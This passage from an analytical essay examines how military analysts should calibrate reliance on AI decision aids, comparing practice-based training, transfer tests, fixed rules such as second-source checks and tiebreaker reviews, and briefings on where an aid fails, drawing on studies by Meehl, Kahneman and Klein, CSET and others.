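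Liu's reanalysis includes a study of a tutorial meant to improve a general skill, knowing one's own ability. The 249 participants solved logic problems. Among those who took the tutorial after misjudging their own performance, the average misjudgement shrank by about a third. But the tutorial had no clear effect on how often people reached the right answer when the AI's advice was wrong (−1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −8.9 to 6.0). Knowing one's own ability is a different skill from looking for an independent source, so the result is only a warning that people can learn a general lesson without making better decisions.

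General scepticism also leads people to reject good advice. In a study of 244 people judging art, those who were more often right when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in that study, but by only 7 in a similar study of 223 dermatologists. However, when the dermatologists started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% for the art judges. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the dermatologists may have resisted bad advice as much from stubbornness as from an ability to recognise it.

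Hawley favours a general attitude he calls "intelligent wariness", which he associates with air traffic controllers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He admits that crews find it hard to stay wary, and argues that trust in an automated system will always be specific to the situation. Checking also takes time. A Patriot crew with ten seconds, or even a minute, can hardly look for an independent source, but a staff planning tomorrow's attack often can. General habits may therefore be most useful in Case B, where exercises offer too few decisions to teach much about a particular aid.

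### A transfer test

Trainers can find out whether a lesson carries over by training people on one version of the aid in one scenario and testing them on another version in another scenario. For Case A, they could randomly assign analysts to three groups. The first would practise with the aid and see the correct answers. The second would spend the same time labelling vehicles without the aid and also see the answers. The third would get no training. If the first two groups did equally well on the test, the first would have learned to recognise vehicles but nothing useful about the aid.

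The test would need several conditions, because a lesson may hold under one change but not another. The table compares the specific rule about nets with a general habit of checking a label against a different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera.

| Test condition | Labelling vehicles under nets without the aid | Checking with a different sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, same terrain | Helps | Helps if the analyst has time |
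| New version that does better under nets | Harms | Still helps, but less often |
| New terrain with decoys in the open | Does not help with the decoys | Helps unless the decoys also fool the other sensor |

The condition with the improved aid is important because, if the aid only ever got worse, analysts who had merely become suspicious would appear to have learned something. For this reason, Liu recommends reporting performance on both right and wrong advice. Liu also recommends measuring how people perform before they see the advice. In a study of 258 people planning trips, those with more complex tasks seemed more vulnerable to wrong advice, but most of the difference was already present in the answers they gave before seeing it.

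Such a test is feasible for vehicle labels. Suppose training raises accuracy on camouflaged vehicles from 70% to 75%, and each analyst labels 40 of them, drawn at random from a large collection. If analysts' underlying accuracy typically varies by five percentage points, researchers would need nearly 40 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, using the same one-sided test as before. Testing forecasts would take longer, and comparing complete plans would be even harder.

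A successful test would show that a lesson holds under the changes the trainers chose, but war may bring others. Units could extend the test into operations by logging each decision to accept or override the AI's advice, then later establishing the correct answer for a random sample of those decisions, including overrides. If the lesson holds in operations, analysts who did well in the exercise should also be better at telling right advice from wrong in the sample.

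## When instruction or a fixed rule does better than practice

An army could have testers measure where the aid fails and tell analysts the result. Analysts would then not each have to learn from practice when to override the aid, although trainers who test whether a lesson carries over assume they must. The army might tell analysts that the aid is right on only 70% of camouflaged vehicles and leave the decision to them. Or it might forbid them to accept the aid's label on a camouflaged vehicle without a second source, such as a thermal image. Testers would need a few hundred labelled images once, while each analyst who learned from practice would need about that many.

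### Consistency

The argument for rules goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information and still did better in almost every case.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made a much larger comparison. Kahneman and Klein report that it covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Grove and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

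Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency, because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. They describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although each model used only its clinician's own way of weighing the scores and applied it the same way every time.

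Inconsistency could easily cancel what an analyst gains from practice in Case A. Labelling all 40 camouflaged vehicles without the aid yields four more correct labels per batch of 200 than accepting all the aid's labels. An analyst with only a rough feel for this might work without the aid on half of the camouflaged images, gaining two correct labels, but also mistakenly do so on a tenth of the clear ones, losing 1.6. The net gain would be only 0.4 correct labels per batch.

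Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform people when the cues are weak, or when a task is so predictable that lapses of attention cause most of the errors. They do not conclude that people are inept. Where cues are simple and valid and feedback is rapid, people usually find the cues themselves. A net is easy to see, but it is a weak sign of whether the analyst or the aid is right, since the analyst beats the aid by only ten percentage points under nets. On Kahneman and Klein's account, a cue this weak suits a rule.

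The analogy with Grove's studies is loose, however. The formulas in those studies predicted the outcome itself, whereas the camouflage rule only determines when to look further, and someone still has to recognise the camouflage net.

Kahneman and Klein also list five conditions for building and using an algorithm. Klein's school considers these conditions stringent. The table shows how they apply to rules about when to rely on an aid.

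| Condition | Case A: labels on camouflaged vehicles | Case B: forecasts of enemy intent |
|---|---|---|
| The list of variables is adequate | Probably, though testers may have overlooked snow or decoys | Doubtful, because nobody has a full list of what moves an enemy commander |
| Someone can measure the outcome reliably | Yes, if testers place the vehicles | Only for narrow questions, such as whether a battalion crosses a river by midnight |
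| There are many similar cases | Thousands of images | Few, and each campaign differs |
| The benefit justifies the cost | Yes, if many analysts use the aid | Hard to say without an error rate |
| Change is unlikely to make the rule obsolete | Only until the next update | Unlikely to hold, because the enemy adapts |

### A rule that replaces the decision

A rule can also remove the need to decide whether to accept or override an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

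The researchers calculated how this rule would have performed on ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 human judgments on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. They compared it with the results of people who saw the AI's advice and made the final choice. The rule did better on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data.

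The rule's gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they adopted the advice only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong, because tiebreakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had seen the advice. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If an aid's accuracy fell sharply in a new theatre, the same rule could do harm.

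In Case A, let *a* again be the aid's accuracy and *h* the analyst's, and suppose that both analysts are equally good and everyone errs independently. The rule's accuracy is then

*ah* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The terms cover the images that the aid and the first analyst both label correctly, those where the second analyst backs a correct colleague, and those where the second analyst backs a correct aid. Accuracy is 96.5% on clear images and 86.4% on camouflaged ones, which gives about 189 correct labels in 200, compared with 184 for the camouflage rule. A second analyst has to review about 45 images.

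Assuming independence probably overstates the rule's score, because a net that fools the aid and one analyst may well fool another. If the second analyst did only as well as the tiebreakers in the ten datasets, the score would be about 179, no better than accepting every label. The rule also needs people who are good at the task. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, the rule did worse than AI advice with explanations. A staff whose forecasts of the enemy were little better than chance would have the same problem.

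### Telling people where an aid fails

A briefing is cheaper than a second analyst, but its effect depends on what it contains, and an overall accuracy figure may achieve little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them its past accuracy was about 76%. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, people ordered to accept every answer would have done much better. The study was small, with test statistics that imply about 27 participants, but it suggests that people can fail to use even a simple and favourable fact about an aid.

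An average also doesn't help people choose which advice to reject. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes general warnings, such as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, from descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI fails. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions in three tasks, including classifying satellite images. They found that the descriptions could raise accuracy because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was stronger.

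Tobias Rieger and colleagues (2025) similarly found that explaining the AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and the AI in a dynamic control task, where the situation keeps changing while a person tries to manage it. Berger and colleagues, who cite this work in their re-analysis of 74 studies, expect such guidance to help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases. This is true in Case A, where the analyst is the better judge only under nets.

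Such a description helps only if it predicts errors, which the extra information that Mishra and colleagues gave their used-car buyers did not.

Seeing errors first-hand does not guarantee that people will draw the right lesson either. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people's reliance on the AI did not differ significantly depending on whether it erred on easy or hard tasks, though there was some evidence that their expectations of its performance did. An analyst who has seen the aid fail under nets might likewise think less of it but keep using it in the same way.

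Some evidence also favours experience. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Trattner also cites evidence that people revise a stated accuracy based on what they then observe. These findings favour showing analysts some of the aid's real errors during the briefing. But more checking helps only if analysts check the right cases, and an analyst who rechecks clear and camouflaged images alike will run out of time for the images that matter.

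### Limits, qualifications and records

CSET recommends both rules and instruction. Commanders should set when, where and in what context their forces may use an aid, and prepare them to change its settings as conditions and the tolerance for risk change. Operators should receive thorough training on what the aid can and cannot do, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam suited to their role. Units should share performance figures with data scientists and testers.

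For Case A, a commander might authorise a named version of the aid's software for daytime images of open country, and require a second source for anything under a net. The examination would check that analysts knew these limits. CSET wants each unit's responsible AI officer to keep records of flaws and mistakes, and these would give testers a reason to tighten or drop a limit.

Rules limiting use are harder to write for Case B. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse, and a language model is very flexible because it will answer any question a staff types. A commander could still let staff use it to draft march tables but forbid them to rely on it alone for an estimate of enemy intent.

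CSET bases these recommendations on its own analysis and presents no trials showing that units that followed them did better than units that did not.

### Where rules fail

Testers face the same problem as trainers, because they work in one setting and issue rules for another. If they never photographed vehicles in snow, they cannot warn analysts about problems that arise in snow. Testers can sample far more conditions than an analyst will see in a month of exercises. However, an analyst who simply follows their rule has no reason to look beyond it and gets no practice in noticing unfamiliar conditions.

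An update to the aid can make both habits and rules harmful, but a headquarters can withdraw a written rule in a day, as long as somebody has tested the new version.

People may also ignore the rule. An analyst with forty images waiting may accept the aid's label for a vehicle under a net rather than wait five minutes for the thermal image. Software could refuse the label until the analyst had opened the second source, but it would need to know that the vehicle was camouflaged. If the analyst has to report the camouflage, they can quickly avoid the check by marking the vehicle as clear. If the software has to detect it, the software may fail on the same images as the aid. Kahneman and Klein expect people to oppose formal decision aids when organisations introduce them, for both good and bad reasons.

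The most serious objection concerns Case B, where testers have no error rate to publish. CSET points out that combat data are scarce, and that models for predicting human interactions are less accurate than those for physical processes. Nobody can tell a staff that the aid is right about enemy intent 70% of the time. The staff could still follow a rule for checking estimates, such as tracing each claim about the enemy to a dated report or writing its own estimate before reading the aid's. Such rules are based on reasoning about how errors arise, and it would be hard to show that they improve plans.

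### Does checking teach?

Someone who follows a rule without thinking may learn nothing from it. In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Trattner theorizes that people who work with an accurate assistant learn to judge for themselves mainly through the checks they make themselves. A check is an attempt to apply the relevant test to the evidence before reading the correct answer, even if the attempt fails.

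The model covers practice in which a person judges whether evidence supports a claim while seeing an assistant's verdict, then reads a correct explanation from another source. If the person can finish the task by copying the verdict, they become less likely to check the evidence as the assistant seems more reliable. If the task is impossible without checking, anyone who seriously tries it will check. Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule by one unit, while reading an explanation without checking strengthens it by only a small fraction of a unit.

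People's estimate of an aid's reliability starts at what they are told and moves towards what they see, by the same formula as in the earlier experiment with the three-task AI. If analysts are told that an aid is right 90% of the time, and give that figure as much weight as ten observed cases, they will estimate its reliability at about 97% after seeing 20 correct labels in a row. On this model, a warning has less effect as more cases pass without errors, and people check the aid less.

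Trattner predicts that people who believe the assistant makes mistakes should later judge better without it, even if they never saw it make one, but that this advantage should disappear if the practice task already forced everyone to check. Trainers could test this. So far there are only simulations, which Trattner says are not empirical validation. The model assumes that a check teaches equally well whatever prompted it, which may be wrong, since a person in doubt may look harder than one filling in a form. The model also does not explain how people recognise which test an unfamiliar claim needs.

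If the theory is right, the design of a drill matters more than the number of labels in it. An analyst who accepts the label "tank" and then reads that the vehicle was a truck has received feedback without checking the label. Trainers could have the analyst first mark whether there is a net and which visible features support the label. In Case B, they could ask the staff which report would reverse the aid's estimate if it proved false, because the staff cannot answer that by copying the estimate.

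### Dividing the work

A rule suits decisions that recur in much the same form, where testers can measure the outcome but the signs of error are too weak for one person to learn reliably. The aid's labels for objects under camouflage nets are an example, until the aid changes. A rule also suits rare but very harmful errors, such as labelling a bus as a tank, because most analysts will never see enough of them to learn from. If an army required an independent check of a building's current use before every strike, its officers would not need to learn from experience when to doubt an old database entry.

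Practice suits the tasks that a rule leaves to people. Analysts learn to pick out a net in a blurred image, and to notice conditions the testers never covered, better from examples than from a sentence in a briefing. A staff working on Case B needs practice in tracing an estimate to its sources quickly enough to inform the commander's decision.

Analysts also need to practice the rule. An analyst who can recite it may still forget it in the tenth hour of a shift, or not know what to do when the thermal image is late or contradicts the label. Drills can include both problems. They can also give feedback on whether the analyst followed the rule, which is much easier to provide than the correct label. To score whether an analyst sought a second source, a controller needs to know only that the vehicle was under a net. A supervisor can make the same check on operational images the next morning,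 including images of vehicles that nobody ever identifies.
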